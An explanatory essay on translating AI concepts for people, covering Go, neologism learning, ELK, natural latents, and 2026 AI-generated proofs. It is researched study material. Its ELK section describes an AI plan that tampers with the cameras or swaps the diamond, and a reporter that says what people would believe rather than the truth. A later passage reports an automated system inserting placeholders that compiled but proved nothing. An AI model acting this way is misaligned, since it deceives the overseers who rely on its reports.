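In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) analysed more than 118,000 Go games going back to 1600 and found that AI had caused only a "modest, short-lived disruption" in how players open. The analysis concentrates on the first two moves, which leave little room for a new idea to show.

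In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) looked at whole-board play instead. They had KataGo predict who would control each point on the board at the end of the game, then added a stone at random and recorded which groups of stones gained or lost together. Their measure, "tension", is high when the fates of many groups depend on each other. Among amateurs, tension falls as players get stronger, because beginners get into messy local fights. Among professionals, it rose to a peak between 2016 and 2019 and has stayed high since. Professionals' games now resemble the programs' games more closely.

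The paper's title claims more than the data can show, because the rise began around 2008, eight years before AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues link the start to earlier, much weaker programs such as Crazy Stone, but other changes in the game could also have contributed. Professionals now leave more of the board unsettled, but they don't handle it as well as the programs do. In balanced games, the professionals' error rate climbs steadily through the late middlegame, while the tournament programs' rate seems to stay low.

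## New words and translators for machine concepts

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves got no words for the ideas behind them. Been Kim, who worked on that study, and two colleagues at Google DeepMind have since argued that people will need such words. Their paper, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025), represents human and machine concepts as two overlapping circles. It proposes coining neologisms, or new words, for concepts outside the overlap.

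They concede that someone could probably describe any machine concept in existing words, if the description can be long and clumsy. The terms around phlogiston suggest that they concede too much, because readers have to learn those terms together. But they argue that people who had to describe a house every time they mentioned one would struggle to discuss houses, and would never arrive at "houseboat" or "courthouse".

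A useful word is neither too specific nor too general. Nobody needs a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, and "thing" covers so much that it conveys almost nothing. For a neural network, a full record of its arithmetic is too specific, while a remark such as "AlphaZero will give up pieces for a better position" is too general for a player to predict a move from. The learner should also be able to grasp the concept with some help, an idea that Hewitt and colleagues take from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky. For this reason, they think champions were well suited to learning from AlphaZero.

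New words can also prevent mistakes that come from reusing old ones. In 2017 OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a language model whose activity roughly tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give the neuron's concept a separate name, because it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment in ways that nobody has worked out.

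### A word made of numbers

A language model turns each word of a prompt, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim add a new word by adding one more embedding. They put the word into ordinary prompts and pair each prompt with one response of the kind they want and one of a kind they don't. A training algorithm then adjusts the new embedding until the model is more likely to give the kind they want. They leave the rest of the model unchanged, so it behaves as before when a prompt doesn't contain the new word.

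The team tried this on Gemma, a Google model that was bad at writing long answers on request. When a prompt told it to "ensure" that a response had 400 to 600 words, or 600 to 1,000, it never did so on the test questions. Many more responses met the limits when the team replaced "ensure" with a new word trained on responses of the right length.

Another new word stood for variety. Its training examples came from a stronger model that received its earlier answers to a question and had to give a different one. The team had Gemma guess a secret number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find the number within 10 guesses 69% of the time, and within 40 guesses over 99% of the time. Gemma guessed 5 or 7 so often that its chance of finding the number within 100 guesses was only about 20%. With the new word in the prompt, its guesses were far more varied and it found the number much more often.

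The new words for length and variety conveyed concepts people already had to the model. Someone consulting an oracle needs words that convey the model's concepts to people, which the paper tries only once. The team had Gemma score its own answers, then trained a new word for "good" on the difference between the highest and lowest scorers. With the new word in place of "good", Gemma wrote an effusive recipe when asked for an "extremely good" tiramisu recipe, but refused to give unsafe recipes when asked for one that was "extremely not good". Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores, so people could learn something about the model's standards from the word. The effect was modest, with average scores of 3.8 out of 5 for the first request and 3.2 for the second.

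### Asking the model what a word means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues taught a small version of Gemma a new word for each of seven kinds of answer, such as flattering, single-sentence or wrong answers. The training examples never described what the words meant, but Gemma could often explain them when asked. It described the wrong answers as "like a digital shrug, a refusal to engage fully with the question".

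Models can make up such descriptions, so the team checked them with what it calls plug-in evaluation. The researchers replaced the new word in the prompt with the description and measured whether Gemma behaved the same way. To get a full description, they asked Gemma twelve questions about the word and had a stronger model condense the replies into an instruction. They also tried single words that Gemma had offered as synonyms.

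In the table, 0% is Gemma's usual behaviour and 100% is the behaviour in the training examples.

| Kind of answer | New word | Full description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattering | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 39% |

In an informal early trial, the team asked Gemma for ten synonyms of a new word that produced single-sentence answers. The oddest was "lack". When the researchers added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, Gemma's average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Its tiramisu recipe ended "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." Gemini 2.5 Flash had never been given the new word, but the same request cut its median answer from 37 sentences to 4.

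Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, meaning a word that people see as unrelated but that has the same effect on a model. Both models come from Google and may have learned from similar text, so other companies' models might not respond to "lack" this way.

Some of the other odd synonyms simply reflect the ordinary word that each new word was copied from before training altered it. The new word for frequent use of "like" began as a copy of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". These fit "single" rather than the concept, and they had almost no effect on Gemma's answers.

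The description of wrong answers scored above 100%, yet it never mentions being wrong. One of its instructions is to reply with "a single, randomly selected word from a predefined, small list". A model that follows this instruction will get nearly every question wrong. A person who relied on the description would expect gibberish, and would not know that a fluent but mistaken answer also counts. Plug-in evaluation therefore shows that a description can reproduce a behaviour in a model, but not that it would teach a person the concept.

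The most machine-like concept in the study was an answer to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a given reference answer. With a new word for this concept, Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the team showed it five examples instead. A person could use the word to get these answers without knowing what they have in common.

The main objection to naming as a kind of explanation is that people can refer to a concept without understanding it, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept this. Researchers have since mostly used new words to control models rather than to explain them. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) uses them to steer models. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) tie harmful behaviour to a new word during training, then delete the word so that users can't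 trigger the behaviour.

A name may still be a good place to start, as the word "density" was for the pupils in Carey's example. Once a language model has a new word, users can ask it for as many examples as they want, and for examples of the opposite. But these experiments tested models, so they don't show whether people could learn a concept this way.

### The diamond in the vault

The other approach is to try to translate the machine's answers into words people already have. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) use an imaginary vault to explore the difficulties.

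An AI system guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for sequences of actions whose predicted video people would approve of. Many of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, in which case the predicted video would still look fine.

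To predict that video correctly, the predictor must somehow represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues call such off-screen information latent knowledge. They want to add a "reporter", which would read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" A truthful "no" would be enough to reject the plan, even if nobody understood how the tampering worked.

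The predictor may have nothing that corresponds to our concept "diamond". It might instead record what is at every point in space. A reporter could still find the diamond by going through the points and working out whether it was in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. In the worst case that Christiano and colleagues consider, the model that predicts best no longer uses any of our familiar categories, and nobody knows how to translate its contents into "diamond" or "robber".

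Developers would naturally train the reporter on cases in which people are sure what happened. The reporter could get all of these right in at least two ways. A "direct translator" works out from the predictor's state whether the diamond is there. A "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after watching the video.

Both reporters answer "yes" if the diamond is safe and "no" if a thief carries it off in full view. They disagree only when the trick would fool people, so people can't label those cases correctly. The reporters therefore get identical scores in training unless people mislabel an example. Even one such mistake gives the human simulator a higher score, because it reproduces the mistake.

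Christiano and colleagues look for a solution by alternately proposing a training method and inventing a case that defeats it. One proposal is to have a person secretly tamper with the vault and then label what happened, so that the labels include tricks that fooled other people. A reporter could still match these labels by simulating a very careful person who checks for every trick that people know, but it would then miss a trick that relied on physics nobody understands.

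AI assistants might teach people the physics they lack, but explaining what a model has learned could take far more computing power than training the model. For example, a system that could both predict a protein's shape and explain why it folds that way might take much more computing power to train than a future version of AlphaFold that only predicts the shape.

Another proposal is to penalise complicated reporters, since a human simulator has to contain a model of a person. But that model has a fixed size, while a translator has to grow as the predictor gets larger and less like us, so beyond some point the simulator is simpler than the translator. *ELK prize results*, also from the Alignment Research Center, considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more. A human simulator could still earn the reward by using the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick among the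 possibilities that a person would think consistent with the video.

These arguments are about what could happen and don't show that ordinary training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues deliberately chose the worst case and thought the problem might well be solvable. They imagine aliens giving us the program that runs our universe and a way to watch it run. Discovering its rules from scratch might have taken us tens of thousands of years, but with the program in front of us, the match between its parts and everyday objects might "click into place" within a few years.

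Human simulators are a concern for anyone who wants understandable answers from an oracle. Their answers would always make sense, because they would never go beyond what people are ready to believe.

### When a translation must exist

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when we can be certain in advance that one model's concepts will translate into another's. They imagine two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them differently. Each uses a latent variable, meaning a quantity that the reasoner infers rather than observes. Write Λ for such a variable. It is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

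- **Mediation:** P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ). Once we know Λ, neither observation tells us anything more about the other.
- **Redundancy:** Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Either observation is enough to work out Λ.

Suppose a factory dyes gloves in pairs. Each pair is either red or blue, and everything else about the two gloves, such as the number of loose threads, varies independently. X₁ is the left glove and X₂ is the right one. Alice uses the pair's colour to explain why the gloves match, while Bob uses the vat the pair was dyed in. Vats 1 to 3 hold red dye, and vats 4 and 5 hold blue.

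Colour meets both conditions. The vat meets only the first, because nobody can tell from a red glove which of the three red vats it came from. Bob can therefore work out Alice's concept from his own, but Alice can't work out Bob's from hers.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that this holds in general. If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any latent Bob uses that meets the mediation condition. We can see why in the glove example, where we can read the colour from either glove. Once we fix the vat, the gloves are independent, so the two readings must be independent too. But they always agree, and independent readings can always agree only if neither can vary, so every pair from a given vat must have the same colour.

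No other latents have this guarantee. Bob could use a complete description of either glove as his latent, since both meet the mediation condition. Alice's concept is certain to translate into both descriptions only if each glove reveals it on its own.

The theorem also allows for small errors. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, then another 1,000 times. Both batches will nearly always have the same majority, heads or tails. Knowing the majority in one batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

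Temperature is another example. In a gas that has reached equilibrium, any fairly large portion gives nearly the same temperature, and the detailed motions in two distant portions are otherwise almost independent. Temperature is therefore approximately natural, and anyone whose model fully explains what the two portions have in common can calculate it, even without a word for it. But someone can calculate a quantity without knowing what it means, as Boerhaave's mistake about thermometers shows.

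### How far the guarantee reaches

If "diamond" is natural over some pair of observations, then a machine whose concepts explain the link between those observations has what it needs to answer questions about diamonds. Likewise, if a machine forms a new concept that is natural, people who can explain the same link have what they need to define it, even if nobody has grouped things that way before.

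Natural latents don't always exist, though. The heights of two sisters are related, but neither height reveals a shared quantity that accounts for the whole relation. Choosing the observations also takes care. In the vault example, a camera view that a thief can fake can't be one of them, because it doesn't determine whether the diamond is there.

The theorem requires both sides to make the same predictions, but people consult an oracle because it predicts better than they do. People could adopt the oracle's predictions, but they might then have no concepts that explain those predictions, and the theorem would not apply. It is most useful for ordinary things that people and machines predict about equally well. Even then, somebody has to work out which words refer to which natural latents, as Wentworth and Lorell note.

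Natural latents can also differ greatly between people whose predictions are only nearly the same. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a communication line that carries a million random bits. One engineer is almost certain that the output copies the input, and another is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view about a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being right. The natural latent is the entire message for the first engineer but empty for the second, because unrelated noise has nothing in common with the input.

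The engineers' predictions differ by only about 50 bits on a standard measure. After seeing 50 output bits match the input, the second engineer would think the two views equally likely. Yet one engineer's latent contains a million bits and the other's contains none.

A commenter on the post doubted that this was a defect, since a short paper about a decisive experiment can change how researchers divide up their subject. Chemistry supports the commenter's point, because a few careful weighings counted heavily against phlogiston. There is also a partial repair. According to *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural*, if a latent stays approximately natural however we weight several models, it is approximately natural for each model separately.

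### Wentworth and Yudkowsky on alien concepts

Wentworth expects most human concepts to have counterparts in advanced AI systems. This is the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that very different minds in the same world will form much the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell argue that because children learn a word from a handful of examples, they must have done most of the sorting into categories before they hear it. Researchers have also looked inside neural networks and found concepts that people recognise.

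Many of those networks learned from human writing and photographs, which could explain the resemblance. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that current AI systems have to understand what people mean by "honesty" and "helpfulness" very early in their development. AlphaZero is better evidence for the hypothesis because it learned many human chess concepts without seeing a human game, but chess is a very small domain.

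Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who expects superhuman AI to destroy humanity, is much more pessimistic. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth (2024) guesses that they disagree mostly because Yudkowsky rejects the hypothesis. In a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism, Yudkowsky called an AI's thinking "utterly alien on a staggering scale". If so, a faithful translation of "human" into a machine's terms might be too long for anyone to get right, and a machine with the goal of keeping humans around might keep something else instead. Wentworth thinks a 99% chance of doom would then be reasonable, and puts the chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this at 10–20%.

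One reader replied that an AI able to talk with people must be able to use their concepts when it needs to, just as a physicist can solve a school mechanics problem without quantum theory. Wentworth answered with an extreme case, an AI that models the whole world as quantum fields. This AI would be a human simulator: it could hold a conversation by predicting which sounds would lead to the outcome it was aiming for, and pass an exam by predicting which answers the examiner would mark correct. Wentworth was playing devil's advocate and doesn't expect real systems to work like this, but the case shows that fluent conversation isn't proof of shared concepts.

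Another reader pointed out that the AI's predictions would stay tied to a real person only while a human overseer was present. Without one, "what a person would accept" could mean only whatever substitute the AI had learned.

Yudkowsky's own reply was milder than the 2022 list. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI might well have a recognisable concept of electrons, but expected larger differences in concepts to do with possible actions, and the largest in concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings, including human values. Yudkowsky also suspected that more of the disagreement was about whether training can point an AI at the goals its builders intend. Wentworth had little faith in such training either, and so doubted that it explained more of the disagreement.

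David Jilk argued that an AI with concepts completely incommensurable with ours couldn't learn from our books and would have to rebuild science by experiment, which might take decades. If it shared enough concepts to read the books, it could probably learn what people value too. This is a good reply to the claim that machines will be entirely alien, but it works less well against Yudkowsky's milder view that an AI could share our concepts of physics and still lack the ones we use to think about ourselves.

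Yudkowsky's example of such a concept was "easy to understand". Easiness depends on effort, and an AI that never makes an effort might have no use for the idea. It might instead sort problems by which methods solve them. Such a machine would have difficulty judging whether an explanation was too hard for a person, although it could find out by setting the person exercises, like Krenn and Champion's "Teacher AI".

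## The AI-found proofs of 2026: checked by machine, then explained to people

In 2026 AI systems answered several mathematical questions that people had failed to answer for decades. These answers are the closest thing yet to those of Bostrom's imagined oracle, except that mathematicians can check a proof without trusting whoever produced it. In the most famous case, mathematicians knew within a day or so that the result was right, but almost nobody could explain why it was true.

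### Checking without understanding

Mathematicians normally leave out the steps of a proof that they consider obvious, so readers need to know the subject to fill them in. Lean, the language Project LANA is using on the disputed abc proof, allows no such gaps. Automated tools can supply routine steps, but a small program called the kernel then checks that every step applies one of a short list of rules to something already established. A person who knew these rules but no mathematics could do the same check, given enough time.

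Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists four questions that the number theorist Kevin Buzzard asks about any Lean proof written by AI. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it exploit a bug in the kernel? Software can answer the last three, but the first needs a person who knows the subject. In Lean, for example, 1 divided by 0 equals 0, so a formula copied carelessly from a textbook may mean something different there.

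In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map. It was the first proof mathematicians had faced that nobody could read through. Appel and Haken listed nearly two thousand arrangements of countries and showed that every map contains at least one. A computer then spent over a thousand hours showing that any map containing one of these needs only four colours if all smaller maps do. So there can be no smallest map that needs five. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that anyone who accepted this as a proof had changed the meaning of the word. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a version that a proof assistant, a program like Lean, could check from start to finish.

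People understood the plan of the four-colour proof from the beginning, but it had too many cases for them to survey. The proof resembles a chess tablebase in this way, and nobody needed a new concept to follow it.

### The Jacobian conjecture

On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture on social media. Monash Lens' *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* takes its title from his post. Four months later Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

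The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. For example, one such map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), and we can undo it by sending (u, v) to (u − v², v). A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches or shrinks space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map is locally invertible, meaning that two points very close together never land in the same place. For polynomials in complex numbers, a determinant that is never zero has to be constant. The conjecture, which dates from 1939, held that any such map has a polynomial inverse, so two points could never land in the same place, however far apart they were.

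Alpöge's counterexample, which he found with the AI model Claude Fable, sends (x, y, z) to these three numbers:

F₁ = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

F₂ = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

F₃ = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), as anyone can confirm with school algebra. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, checked the map in the proof assistant Isabelle on the day of the announcement, and checks in Lean, another proof assistant, appeared the same day. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, but it is still open in two.

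Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at UCLA, explained the example a day later in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). He found the counterexample extremely quick to verify, but thought that in this form it looked like a "massive miracle". The determinant of such a map could have over 1,300 non-constant terms, and here all of them cancel. Three polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each, so a brute-force search was unlikely to find the map.

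### Making the example look natural

Tao's explanation starts from multiplication. Let L = as + bt and Q = cs² + dst + et². Their product LQ is a cubic with four coefficients. Most cubics are a product of three different linear factors. Any of the three can be L, and the other two multiply to give Q, so three different pairs (L, Q) have the same product.

Tao then requires the quantity a²e − abd + cb², called the resultant, to equal 1. The resultant is zero exactly when L and Q have a root in common, so this condition rules out a shared root. It also fixes the scale of L and Q, since otherwise we could double L and halve Q without changing the product. If we change L and Q very slightly, the roots of the cubic move very slightly, and we can still tell which one belongs to L. The map is therefore locally invertible, although it sends three pairs to one cubic.

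This is nearly a counterexample, but the conjecture is about ordinary space. The pairs with resultant 1 form a curved four-dimensional set, and no polynomial change of coordinates turns that set into ordinary four-dimensional space. Tao gets around this by keeping only the pairs whose product has an s²t coefficient of 1. This adds the equation ad + bc = 1 and leaves a three-dimensional set, which looks no more likely than the first to be convertible into ordinary space.

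It is ordinary three-dimensional space. When a is not zero, we can choose b and c freely and solve the two equations for d and e. When a is zero, the equations become cb² = 1 and bc = 1, so b and c must both be 1, and d and e are free. With some more algebra, Tao finds three coordinates that cover both cases, and multiplication written in those coordinates is essentially Fable's map.

This makes the original formula much easier to read. The recurring expression 1 + xy is b. The first line is the cubic's last coefficient, b times e, and the other two lines are twice the first and third coefficients. The three points that land together are the three ways of splitting s²t − ¼t³ = t(s − ½t)(s + ½t).

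There are three essentially different ways to cut a three-dimensional slice, and only one of them gives ordinary space. Tao can verify this by calculation but still has no fully satisfying geometric reason for it. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen explain which combinations of variables appear in the formula but call the coefficients an open problem. Tao's construction produces the coefficients as well.

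Others had already explained the example in more geometric terms, and Tao rewrote their explanation with as little algebraic geometry as possible. He used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm some of the calculations. His post uses resultants, which date from the nineteenth century or earlier, so a mathematician who reads it learns a new use for old concepts.

### Points one unit apart

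The mathematician Paul Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives more if we choose its scale well. Since 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², a point well inside a grid of whole numbers has 16 neighbours at a distance of √65, and we can shrink the grid until that distance is 1. At a distance of √1105, it has 32.

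Larger grids allow still more neighbours, but the increase is slow. Among n points, the number of neighbouring pairs grows roughly as n^(1 + c/log log n) for some constant c (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*), so the number of neighbours per point grows more slowly than any fixed positive power of n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better.

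In May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model found arrangements that do. Park (2026), in *Automation Without Understanding*, reports that the model used tools from algebraic number theory, including class field towers. The grid is connected to that subject because we can treat the point (a, b) as the number a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. In this number system 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and a distance such as √65 occurs in many directions because 65 has several factors that split like this.

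Larger number systems have more dimensions and more ways to factor, and we can project their points onto a plane. In most families of these systems, the points become too sparse as the dimensions increase. A class field tower is a sequence of number systems, each built on the one before, that avoids this problem. In 1964 Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich proved that some of these towers never end. Number theorists knew about the towers, but for decades nobody used them to improve on the grid that geometers knew.

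The mathematician Timothy Gowers said that the model "made use of some highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Gowers, Alon and seven colleagues published a paper on the day of OpenAI's announcement. They wrote a short, "digested" version of the proof, verified it, and added their individual reflections. According to Park, they said that human experts had to discuss, simplify and improve the argument before the field could absorb it.

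Other mathematicians soon built on the result. In the same month Will Sawin, another of the nine, published *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). Thomas Bloom, Sawin and two others then disproved a related conjecture in *The sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers* (2026), which cites the nine authors' account. (The conjecture said, roughly, that no large set of numbers can have both few different sums and few different products. For example, adding two whole numbers from 1 to 10 gives only 19 different sums, but multiplying two gives 42 different products.) Mochizuki's theory has had little independent use of this kind.

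Lean was less help here than with the Jacobian counterexample. Park describes one team that asked an automated system to formalise the disproof. Lean's libraries lacked some of the number theory the disproof needed, and the system used placeholders in its place that compiled but proved nothing. Another team finished a formalisation, but only by assuming the two deepest theorems instead of proving them. Experts understood the proof before a computer had checked all of it.

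### Fluids, forces and quantum computers

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in finite time. OpenAI announced in September that it can, if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The announcement set off a dispute over credit, as Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports.

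Tao (2026) described the strategy behind similar results for several related equations by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. They start with a flow and add a small, fine ripple in one place. The existing flow amplifies the ripple until the ripple dominates, and then they add a finer one. The approach came from two human mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Buckmaster explained the key ideas to Tao by phone, which Tao called "a refreshing change from AI-based communication modalities". Buckmaster and Alpöge had spent weeks reworking the AI's contributions into an acceptable form, and events forced them to publish earlier than planned.

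OpenAI released both a written proof and a Lean proof. Torres reports that Alexander Bastounis and two colleagues showed that the two proofs do not correspond. A successful Lean check therefore does not show whether the written proof is right, and someone who studies the written proof to learn why the theorem is true might learn a flawed argument.

On 20 November Alpöge and Buckmaster released a proof of Navier–Stokes blowup with no outside force. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked it second of three new results by how well people had digested them. Ranked first was a readable proof for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction. The Navier–Stokes paper was "technically human-readable" but still needed a proper write-up. It computes an approximate solution that repeats itself at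 smaller and smaller scales, then proves that an exact solution lies close to it, a strategy that experts had expected to work.

Two other results from the autumn also built on older ideas. In October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Douglas, Gross and colleagues, a committee of five outside experts, accepted the proof in November and pointed to earlier human work that it relies on. Another part of the problem, the "mass gap", was still unsolved.

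In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, using a system that found the proof on the third day of its run. The theorem limits how much less of its data a quantum computer needs to read than an ordinary computer does. Scott Aaronson reported the same month that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it, and that it had been verified with the software Lean.

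### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which Alpöge proved with Claude, came last in Tao's ranking. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the important points where a function called zeta equals zero lie on a single line. This implies that the number of primes up to x never differs from a standard estimate by much more than √x. When x is a trillion, there are about 37.6 billion primes up to x, and √x is only a million.

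Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Its 17 million lines are probably more than all the Lean code that people had ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The Lean community certified the proof the next day. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports four further checks at the University of Waterloo. In one, an independently written kernel checked all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the result depends on and found no errors.

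So mathematicians could be confident of the theorem while, as Buzzard put it, "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett 2026, *After the heroes*).

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) outlines the argument. If zeta had a zero off the line, certain running totals over the primes would eventually rise too high. The proof shows that they stay low throughout long stretches of numbers, such as from 10,000 to a million, and that such stretches occur arbitrarily far out. Experts understand well how the theorem follows from this bound. The difficult part is the bound itself, which uses chains of about √x "theta lifts", an established way of turning one highly symmetric function into another.

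Alpöge says the argument descends from one that Sergei Stepanov used for a simpler version of the problem. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats. If we can build one with a zero repeated ten times at every point we want to count, there are at most ten such points. Repeated zeros involve derivatives, which whole numbers don't have, so the long chain of theta lifts serves as a substitute.

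That substitute is the best candidate for a new concept in these proofs, though its parts are old. Torres reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio told Quanta the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last fifty years. Noam Brown of OpenAI has said his company's model Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics", according to The Algorithmic Bridge. None of the mathematicians quoted here describes a concept that people had tried and failed to learn. So far, the main obstacles to understanding the Riemann proof have been its length and the number of specialities it combines.

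People began shortening the original proof at once. On 21 November Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide in the style of classical number theory, written with Claude and two other AI systems, and the next day he posted a 265-page version. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original's length. They also posted an edition meant for reading, which has 300,000 lines. A week later, *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gave a short derivation.

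These accounts still leave out the hardest part. Rubinstein's guide reduces the bound to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright, and Holtz says that the key arithmetic estimate is not derived there. In one way, readers are stuck much as Project LANA's members are. But LANA's members don't know whether their problem can be solved, whereas Lean has verified every step of the Riemann proof, so readers can put all their effort into finding out how it works.

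### Is understanding keeping up?

Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, divides solving a problem into five stages: finding a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, having other mathematicians digest it, and making it part of the standard theory. AI has sped up the first two stages most, and Tao predicts "proof indigestion" at every later stage. The last stage, in which a theorem gets "its right proof rather than its first proof", is the slowest and, in Tao's view, the most valuable.

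The numbers support Tao's view. OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt, according to Torres. Nine experts read the unit distance disproof. Finding nine for every October result would mean filling almost 3,400 places, and few mathematicians know any one of the subjects well enough to fill them. Quanta Magazine reports that Hexagon, a new server for mathematics papers, now asks contributors to state how much of a paper they understand.

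A few days before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, Tao (2026) also worried that a mainly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. He pointed out that engineers can already simulate fluids well, so the answer has little direct use. The problem was valuable mostly for the ideas that people would develop while solving it.

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, arguing that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight. On this definition, Alpöge's code was not a proof in November but could become one later, with no change to the code, once enough people had studied it. It seems simpler to say that it was a proof all along and that people did not yet understand it. Their complaint still applies to anyone who treats the certificate as the end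 of the work.

More encouragingly, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) describes an earlier AI proof, of a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, that human experts had already made sense of by October. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Aaronson expected distilling the ideas to take years. Within five days the proof had become shorter by more than most people would have predicted, though he may still be right, since a shorter program isn't necessarily clearer. On 1 December hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne talk about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

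### Missing false starts

None of these explanations retraces the machine's search. Rubinstein, Sernau and Holtz all replaced the original Riemann argument with something shorter or more familiar, and the nine-author unit distance paper did the same. Alpöge came closest. He wrote a long account of how he and Claude had found the pieces of the argument, but another mathematician advised him to get to the point, and he instead published a dated list of steps that Claude had compiled. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline of the argument "reads like it was written by an insane person".

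That is only slight evidence against retracing. The list was a few lines long and used advanced terms without explaining them, whereas Lakatos's pupils start with cubes. It also included the ideas that worked but not the objections that ruled out other ideas.

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao says that authors can help readers digest a proof by describing the insights and failed attempts behind it, and that current AI tools are "quite opaque" about theirs. An apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma in a human proof is also useful, because it shows where the author struggled. An AI system can polish a proof until the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. Tao learned how the mathematician Jean Bourgain thought by working through his difficult papers.

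*In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (Schliesser, 2026) discusses Tao's comparison of an AI proof to a helicopter that takes people to their destination without the journey. One reader replied that a teleporter would be a better comparison, since people can at least see which way a helicopter flies. A full record of the search might not show people how the model found the proof, because a model's written reasoning can leave out what led to its answer.

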